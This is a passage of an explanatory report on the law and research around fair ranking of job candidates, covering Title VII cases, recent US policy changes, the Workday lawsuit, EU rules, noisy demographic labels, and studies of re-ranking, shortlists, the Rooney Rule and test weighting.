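Selecting men and women at equal rates may have almost no downside for an employer. But a platform can do it only if it can legally use gender and has data on which candidates are women. In the United States, it is unclear whether the law allows platforms to use gender this way. Data on race is harder to get than data on gender, because few candidates have reported their race.

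### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing decisions about people on their group. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification.

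The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, describes the three steps of a claim:

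1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An employer that finds too few women on its first page can therefore face a disparate impact claim from a woman if it leaves the order alone, or a disparate treatment claim from a man who drops to page two if it moves women up because they are women. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face no extra burden when they bring disparate treatment claims.

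### The ban on adjusting scores

In 1982, New York State gave an exam to 275 prison officers who wanted to become captains. Of the 32 minority candidates, 8 passed, which was about half the pass rate of the other candidates. The state then graded minority candidates on a separate curve that gave both groups the same average. Eight more minority candidates passed, and nobody who had already passed now failed. But the order changed, and the highest-scoring minority candidate moved to the top of the whole list.

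Other candidates sued. In Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission (1984), a federal appeals court held that the unequal pass rates could justify voluntary steps that took race into account, even without proof that the exam was poor. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether this adjustment had unnecessarily harmed the other candidates.

Congress ended the practice in 1991. It banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs, or "otherwise alter[ing] the results" by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the separate cut-offs and bonus points that equalised selection rates in the bell-curve example, at least when the scores come from a test. The ban has no exception for scores that underrate a group. An employer that finds its test underrates every woman by half a standard deviation can't add that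 amount to women's scores and must fix or replace the test instead.

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the employer threw away exam results instead of adjusting them. New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose which firefighters to promote. Nineteen of the 77 candidates for lieutenant were Black, and six of them passed, but the city could consider only the ten highest scorers for its eight vacancies, and all ten were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

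The court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. This seems to give developers of ranking software more freedom while they are choosing features and training data than after the system has produced a list.

### Does re-ranking a search list break these rules?

No court appears to have decided whether a platform may reorder search results by sex or race. There are reasonable arguments on both sides.

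One view is that re-ranking amounts to adjusting scores. Choosing the best-scoring woman for a reserved place has the same effect as a lower cut-off for women, and the 1991 ban covers referring candidates as well as selecting them. Even if a search score isn't a test result, the general rule against disparate treatment applies, since a man pushed from 25th to 26th loses his place on the first page because of his sex.

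The other view is that a search list is a recruiting aid. The people on it have usually not applied for the job, the score is a prediction from a profile, and the recruiter can still contact anyone on any page. Nobody has earned position 25 the way the New Haven firefighters earned their marks. Supreme Court precedent also allows some voluntary plans to correct an imbalance. In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the court let a California county promote a woman who scored 73 in an interview over a man who scored 75, under a plan that treated sex as one factor among several.

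The Office of Legal Counsel argues that more recent decisions have undercut such precedents. It also goes further than Ricci by treating even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to change the racial balance. On that reading, a developer who dropped a feature to raise the number of Black candidates could be breaking the law, even though the software never used race, but would be safe if they dropped it because it predicted performance badly.

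The case against re-ranking seems stronger when the list orders actual applicants by an assessment, as pymetrics did, and weaker when a recruiter is browsing profiles. But position still affects who gets contacted, so it is hard to argue that nobody loses anything. The legal risk also gives developers a reason to use corrections that ignore group membership in the ranking, which Lipton and colleagues proved are usually less accurate than separate cut-offs for each group.

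### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs federal agencies to stop prioritizing such cases, but an executive order cannot change Title VII or the court decisions interpreting it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the agency's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain biases, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

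The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. It would keep disparate-impact claims only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and it would make each of the three steps harder for the person suing:

| Step | The opinion's reading | What it could mean for a ranking |
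|---|---|---|
| Cause | The person suing must show that one specific practice caused the gap | Outsiders can't usually tell retrieval, scoring and re-ranking apart |
| Business necessity | The practice need only be a reasonable way to pursue a valid aim | A score that predicts replies to recruiters might be enough |
| Alternative | It must work just as well, including on cost | Equal selection rates fail if they lower expected performance even slightly |

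The opinion does not discuss ranking software, so the last column applies it to the systems described in earlier sections. Correcting a score that underrates women could still pass the third test, because the new ranking would be at least as accurate as the old one.

The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), another law firm's summary, advises employers that they can still be liable but should expect defendants to use the department's arguments. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), arguing that the law rightly judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

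The EEOC plans to withdraw the four-fifths guideline, along with the rest of the guidelines that contain it. The plan went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule appears to have come out by early December. The federal government's personnel office has already dropped the guidelines from federal hiring. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes that rule, which has been in effect since 31 July and still requires job-related selection methods.

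Withdrawal would matter less than it may seem. The four-fifths threshold was never law in itself, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The National Law Review notes that employers would lose an official method for proving that a selection procedure is job-related but would still have to prove it. Courts may go on using the same methods out of habit.

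### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits now matter more. In the most closely watched, Mobley v. Workday, job applicants sued a supplier of hiring software. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. If that theory succeeds, a platform could be liable for how it ranks candidates, even though employers do the hiring.

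Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three disputed Workday features. Two compare an application or résumé with a job. The third, Fetch, is fairly similar to a candidate search because it finds past applicants for recruiters. The applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025, the court provisionally let people over 40 join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for the other claims. It argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer switches on and configures the features separately.

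The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Nobody has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. The dispute over grouping the claims matters because results can differ greatly between positions that use the same supplier, as the pymetrics study found.

The change in federal policy affects this case less than it might. The Office of Legal Counsel left out age discrimination because age, unlike race, is not a "suspect class" in constitutional law, so age claims don't raise the same problems. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there.

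### State and city rules

Since 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems, including software that screens or ranks candidates. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias and what they did about the results. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves by blaming an AI system.

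New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially help to decide who gets hired or promoted. Auditors calculate selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that selects one group at half the rate of another.

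The city's guidance limits what these audits can reveal about search rankings in two ways. The audits need not cover tools that employers use to search a résumé bank or find people who have not applied, which seems to leave out most recruiter searches. Auditors also may not use inferred race or gender. This rule prevents guesswork, but it leaves auditors with little data when few candidates have reported their race or gender.

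Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

### European Union law

EU law allows more positive action than current American policy does, but it also limits preferences for less-qualified candidates. In the leading case, Abrahamsson and Anderson v Fogelqvist (2000), the University of Gothenburg had offered a professorship to a woman over a slightly better-qualified man, under a rule that favoured sufficiently qualified members of the under-represented sex. The European Court of Justice held that the rule was unlawful. Employers may prefer a woman when the candidates' merits are equal or nearly so, as long as they assess everyone objectively and consider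 individual circumstances.

The precision of a score therefore matters legally. If a score has a reliability of 0.8, its typical error is √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations. Two candidates whose scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations are then equal for most practical purposes, and swapping them looks more like a permitted tie-break than like the Gothenburg appointment. A re-ranking rule that moves a woman above a much better-qualified man would be harder to defend.

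The stage of hiring also matters. In Badeck, another case from 2000, the court accepted a German state's rule that guaranteed qualified women at least half of the interview places in fields where they were under-represented. A place on a results page seems closer to an interview than to an appointment. If so, a platform would have a better case for balanced pages in Europe than in the United States. However, the German rule applied to public employers and to women who met every requirement of the job.

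The EU's AI Act classifies software for recruiting, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable measures against them. The Act doesn't set a target for any group's share of a candidate list. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems.

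European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes race and health but not gender or age. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as artificial records, won't do. They must limit access to the data, avoid passing it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Act doesn't oblige candidates to provide the data, so developers may still lack it.

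### Who belongs to which group?

About 6% of LinkedIn's American members report their race or ethnicity, so a pool of 200 would include about 12 people who had done so. Those 12 may not be typical, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer.

Federal data could also become scarcer. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers with 100 or more staff break down their workforce by job category, sex and race. The EEOC estimates that these reports cost employers about $273 million and take them 5.2 million hours a year, according to the National Law Review. The reports cover employees rather than candidates, but they help to show what share of the workforce each group could realistically make up. A separate plan would end employers' duty to keep records that let them compare selection rates by group.

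A platform that lacks reported data has to infer each person's group, usually from a name, and some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose it mislabels a random 10% of the women and 10% of the men in the running example. It correctly labels 54 of the 60 women, but also labels 14 men as women. The 68 people labelled as women make up 34% of the pool of 200, but only 79% of them are women. The other 132 people are labelled as men, and six of them are women.

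If the platform gives 30% of its places to people labelled as women, and the two groups have similar scores, women's real share is

0.30 × 0.794 + 0.70 × 0.045 = 0.27

This is 27% instead of 30%, or 6.8 women on the first page instead of 7.5. The platform could correct for this by aiming for 34%, the labelled share of the pool. But that works only if men and women have similar scores, in which case re-ranking has little to do. When women's scores are lower, the men mislabelled as women tend to score higher than the real women and take many of the places meant for them:

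| Women on the first page, on average | No re-ranking | 30% labelled as women | 34% labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women have similar scores | 7.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Women average half a standard deviation lower | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Every woman scores below every man | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, re-ranking with perfect labels would close the gap of 3.7 women. With 10% of labels wrong, re-ranking closes only about a third to a half of the gap. In the bottom row, the 14 mislabelled men take the first 14 places meant for women, and no woman appears before position 50. The platform would still count 7 women on the first page.

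Labeling errors do more harm when a group is small. If an ethnic minority has 20 members in a pool of 200 and 10% of labels are wrong, the platform correctly labels 18 of them and wrongly adds 18 other people. Half of the people it then tries to help are not in the group. Real labels for race may be much less accurate, judging by the 65.5% agreement in the LinkedIn audit.

A better algorithm can remove only part of these losses. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, assume that labelling errors are random and independent, and that the platform knows each candidate's probability of belonging to each group. Their method uses those probabilities instead of treating every label as certain. They prove that, with high probability, each group's real count stays within a margin of its limit. As a fraction of the limit, this margin shrinks roughly in inverse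 proportion to the square root of the number of places. They also prove that no method can do significantly better, because no algorithm can identify which of the uncertain labels are wrong.

The running example shows the size of the problem. Suppose 34% of the places go to people labelled as women, so that the expected number of women is exactly right. The real number would still typically miss its target by these amounts:

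| Top k | Target | Typical miss | As a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 women | 0.9 | 31% |
| 25 | 7.5 women | 1.5 | 19% |
| 100 | 30 women | 2.9 | 10% |

On the first page, uncertain labels therefore matter more than whole-number counting, which forces a miss of only half a place. But the limit depends on the labels, so a platform that persuaded more people to report their group would lower it.

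The assumption of independent errors also makes software that infers race from names look better than it is. Many Black Americans have names that are common among white Americans, so the software is likely to mislabel the same people in every search, and averaging over many lists won't correct those errors.

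## How far have attempts to close the gap gone?

LinkedIn's 2018 trial showed that re-ranking can bring a results page close to parity. Achieving the same balance among the people employers interview and hire is harder, and most of the evidence on those later steps comes from online experiments and simulations.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking the results page | Lower scores for one group, combined with users' attention to the top | LinkedIn's live product; online experiments |
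| Equal numbers on the shortlist | A group's small share of the pool | Simulation using real applications |
| Required interview places | Biased or unreliable judgments before the interview | Employers' hiring records; mathematical models |
| A bonus for uncertain candidates | Too little information about some groups | Simulation using one company's past applicants |
| Reweighting tests and interviews | Score differences between groups | Calculation from published averages |

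### Does a better position lead to more selections?

LinkedIn's trial could not show whether women gained anything from being ranked higher. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju tested this by paying 1,079 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as employers.

Each participant saw three lists of seven men and three women and chose four people from each, in order of preference. The jobs were moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. The candidates' records came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, and the researchers looked for lists with most of the women in the bottom half.

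Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order, or a re-ranked order with women in positions 2, 4 and 6. The researchers call the re-ranked order DetGreedy, after LinkedIn's published algorithm. But with their target of 42% women, that algorithm would have put the women in positions 3, 5 and 8, so they tested a somewhat stronger correction than LinkedIn's.

| Women's share of the people chosen | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
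|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| First choice, event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| First choice, shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| All four choices, moving assistance | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| All four choices, event staffing | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| All four choices, shopping | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Women made up 30% of every list, so re-ranking almost closed the gap in first choices. It made less difference to the full set of four, where the gap was already small. On average, shuffling the list achieved more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

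The effect also depended on the candidates. Re-ranking helped most when the women had records similar to the men's but TaskRabbit had placed them last. Their share of the four choices then rose from about 18% to 24%, averaged over the three jobs. When the men had completed far more tasks, women's share rose from 18% to 22%. When the women had the more attractive records, they already received 46% of the choices, and re-ranking added only one percentage point.

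Sühr and colleagues then swapped the candidates' genders, so that each list had three men and seven women. Re-ranking raised men's share of the four choices from about 26% to 29%. Men in the minority did better than women in the minority for moving assistance, but worse for the other two jobs. Participants' ideas about who suits a job therefore seem to have limited the effect of re-ranking.

All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so the experiment doesn't cover candidates who start on page two. Among participants whose longer comments the researchers read, about one in eight said they had tried to balance men and women. Recruiters filling a real vacancy might behave differently.

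Fabris and colleagues ran a similar online experiment with 142 people in Europe, who chose one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. Half the candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan. When the most suitable candidates were listed first, non-Europeans were on average 12% less likely than Europeans to reach the shortlist. The difference grew to 22% when the list favoured Europeans. It shrank to 1% when the list favoured non-Europeans, but they did not gain the kind of advantage Europeans had with the opposite order.

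A list that favoured Europeans made non-Europeans only 4% less likely to reach the shortlist when participants relied little on position, compared with 41% when they relied on it heavily. Participants relied somewhat less on position when the page showed full profiles without an extra click. In that case, 27% of choices came from the lower half of the list, compared with 22% otherwise. A platform could show full profiles this way without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

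Re-ranking by broad group can also miss the people who need help most. Non-Europeans who had spent their adult lives in Europe reached the shortlist 18% of the time, about as often as Europeans. Recent migrants, whose profiles listed foreign employers and schools and used less common job terms, reached it 12% of the time. Raters who could not see the names or organisations had scored the migrants slightly lower (3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28), so part of the difference may come from how their profiles described their experience.

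### Why a balanced shortlist may not produce balanced hires

Even a hiring manager with no bias can undo part of a correction, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*. They used records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. A typical job drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screen, 7 got past the first interview and 2 received offers.

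Researchers have studied a rule that gives women half of the shortlist. If the pool has fewer women than men, this requires a lower cut-off for women, so the women on the shortlist have lower screening scores on average. A manager whose criteria match the screening software's will also tend to rate them lower. How many jobs women get depends on the correlation between the software's scores and the manager's. They get half if it is 0, but only as many as they would have without the rule if it is 1.

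Suppose that the men and women in the running example are equally qualified, that their scores follow bell curves, and that the shortlist takes the ten highest-scoring people of each gender. The shortlisted women are the top 17% of their group and the shortlisted men are the top 7% of theirs, so the men's screening scores are 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. In the companies' data, the correlation between screening scores and managers' scores averages 0.43, which would put the men 0.18 standard deviations ahead in the manager's scores. If the manager hires the best four of the 20, women get about 43% of the jobs, which is more than their 30% share of the pool but less than half.

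The estimates for the companies' own jobs follow the same pattern. They cover only jobs for which fewer than half of the applicants were women:

| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among simulated hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Legal and public relations | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |

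Women's share ends up furthest from half in engineering, mainly because so few applicants are women. Also, résumés probably show technical skills fairly clearly, so the software and the manager tend to agree.

The hires in this table are simulated, although the applications are real. The companies had recorded decisions rather than scores, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained models to predict the decisions and used the predictions as scores. For this table, they also assumed that managers are unbiased and that men and women are equally qualified. The fall from 50% to 41% is therefore expected even with a fair manager, so a similar fall at an employer is not proof of bias.

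They also tested a shortlist that was still half women but included men and women whom the manager would probably rate about equally. Of the seven methods they simulated, this one led to the most diverse hires, usually with little loss of quality. A target equal to women's share of the pool slightly reduced the number of women hired, because screeners at these companies had passed women at a higher rate than men and the target removed that advantage.

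For a given level of accuracy, screening software improves the quality of hires more when it disagrees with the manager more often, because a second opinion that repeats the first adds little information. Employers may find this hard to accept, since many want software that chooses as their managers would.

### The Rooney Rule and competition between employers

The Rooney Rule applies at the interview stage. In 2023, 56% of S&P 500 companies reported a similar policy for senior jobs, according to *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, by Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues. The paper reports that about a third of interviews by National Football League teams between 2015 and 2022 were with Black candidates, who got only 8 of 56 jobs, or 14%. It also cites a study of law firms that found no noticeable improvement from the Mansfield Rule, which requires firms to draw at least 30% of the candidates they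 consider for leadership roles from under-represented groups. Neither finding shows what would have happened without the rules.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which a reserved place can improve the list of finalists, assumes a biased committee that makes a single decision. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues instead model an unbiased firm that first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. The pool has two groups, m and w, of equal size and ability. A candidate's value to the firm is

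value = score before the interview + what the interview reveals

Both parts follow bell curves, and total value varies equally in the two groups. But the score is more informative about group m, and the interview about group w. This is another form of the unequal uncertainty that can keep a group off the first page when less is known about it.

In one numerical example, the score has a variance of 6 in group m and 4 in group w, and the interview adds 4 for m and 6 for w. If the firm interviews the top 3% of each group by score and hires the best third of those interviewed, group w gets half of the interviews but only about 40% of the jobs. This happens because more of group w's best candidates have unremarkable scores and are never interviewed. If the firm interviewed everyone, the groups would get equal numbers of jobs.

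Without a rule requiring equal interviews, a firm with few interview places prefers the safer candidates from group m. A firm with more places may choose to interview more people from group w, because it learns more from interviewing them, and still hire fewer of them. In that case, the rule would change nothing.

The rule can also have side effects when firms compete. Suppose there are two firms, every candidate prefers the first, and only the first adopts the rule. The first firm replaces some borderline interviewees from group m with borderline candidates from group w. The second firm is now more likely to be able to hire the candidates the first dropped and less likely to be able to hire those the first added, so it moves some of its own interviews from group w to group m.

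Farajollahzadeh and colleagues prove that this makes the second firm hire fewer people from group w when each firm has only a few jobs and no more interviews than jobs. In some of their simulations with more interviews, the second firm's reduction is larger than the first firm's increase, so the two firms together hire fewer people from group w. Some borderline candidates also become less likely to get any job, because they are interviewed by the first firm, where the competition is harder, instead of the second. The strongest candidates in both groups do better, since the first firm now interviews fewer of their close rivals.

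These results come from a model that leaves out prejudice, which may be the main problem in football. They also depend on how the model treats limits on the number of interviews and jobs. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues discuss another two-stage model, by Kim and others, that has no such limits. In that model, rules at the interview stage work better than rules at the hiring stage.

### Giving uncertain candidates a bonus

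An employer that interviews only candidates it already feels sure about learns little about anyone else. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes a résumé screener designed to avoid this. The study used 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

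The researchers compared two models. A conventional one predicted how likely each applicant was to be hired after an interview. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of an applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the same list for the average applicant, and V adds up how much those characteristics vary among the people in the training data. The square root is large for an applicant unlike those people. Adding 1.96 times the square root to the predicted chance gives roughly the top of a 95% confidence range, so the model ranks people by how good they could plausibly be. An applicant with a predicted chance of 8% and an uncertainty of 5 points scores about 18%, ahead of an applicant with a predicted chance of 10% and an uncertainty of 2 points, who scores about 14%.

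Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the pool. The skews below compare their share of interviews with that figure:

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Skew | Hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | −0.32 | 10 |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | −1.13 | 32 |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | +0.63 | 27 |

Compared with the recruiters, the conventional model found far more people the company would hire, but it made the racial gap much worse. The model with the bonus more than reversed the gap, but it led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional model. Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did.

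Anyone with an unusual background can receive the bonus, whatever group they belong to. A version without race, ethnicity or gender among its inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. This could make the method easier to defend in the United States than a quota. The method also selected better candidates than a conventional model with quotas for each group.

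However, the company never used either model. Li and colleagues knew the outcomes only for people the recruiters had interviewed, so they estimated the rest from similar applicants. This would overstate the models' success if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data did not show. As a check, they compared strict and lenient recruiters, who received applications at random. The strict recruiters' choices were no better, which suggests that recruiters had little useful extra information. The researchers still measured success by the company's own hiring decisions, so any bias among its interviewers would remain.

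The gain in diversity may not last. As the model gets data on more people from a group, their bonus shrinks, and they keep their places only if enough of them do well. LinkedIn has proposed a more cautious version of the same idea, which would use about 5% of sessions to learn about little-known candidates.

### Changing the weights on tests and interviews

An employer that uses several selection methods can reduce a gap by changing how much each one counts. The employer still scores everyone by the same rule, so this does not require separate cut-offs for different groups, although the Office of Legal Counsel might object to the purpose of the change.

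Suppose an employer gives a structured interview a weight of w and an ability test a weight of 1 − w, after putting both scores on the same scale. Using the averages that Sackett and colleagues published, the combined score has

validity = (0.42w + 0.31(1 − w)) ÷ s

Black–white difference = (0.23w + 0.79(1 − w)) ÷ s

where s = √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r) is the standard deviation of the combined score, and r is the correlation between the interview and the test. If r is 0.2, the results are:

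| Weight on the interview | Validity | Black–white difference | Selection-rate ratio if 10% of white applicants pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 61% | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The employer can find the best available trade-offs by discarding every mix that another one beats on both validity and balance. This rules out equal weights, because a weight of 61% on the interview predicts performance slightly better and has a smaller gap. The mixes from 61% to 100% form the trade-off curve, which personnel psychologists call Pareto-optimal. Increasing the interview's weight from 61% to 80% lowers validity by about 4% and raises the selection-rate ratio from 0.32 to 0.47, but no mix of the two methods reaches the four-fifths threshold. With more than two methods,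 a computer can search the possible weights in the same way.

The gains usually look larger in the employer's own data than they turn out to be with new applicants. The mix with the smallest measured gap is often one that benefited from luck. In a study of 30 Black and 70 white people, the measured difference on a test typically misses the true one by √(1/30 + 1/70), or 0.22. The true differences between common methods are about as large, since the values listed earlier have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the employer picked a method for its small measured gap, the fraction of the apparent improvement over an average method that would survive is about

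0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.22²) = 56%

With 1,000 people in the same proportions, about 93% would remain. Validity shrinks less. Standard formulas suggest that the weights that look best in a study of 100 people would have a validity of about 0.49 in that study and about 0.47 in later use. A small employer would therefore do better to take its weights from large published studies, as long as its jobs and applicants are similar to those in the studies.
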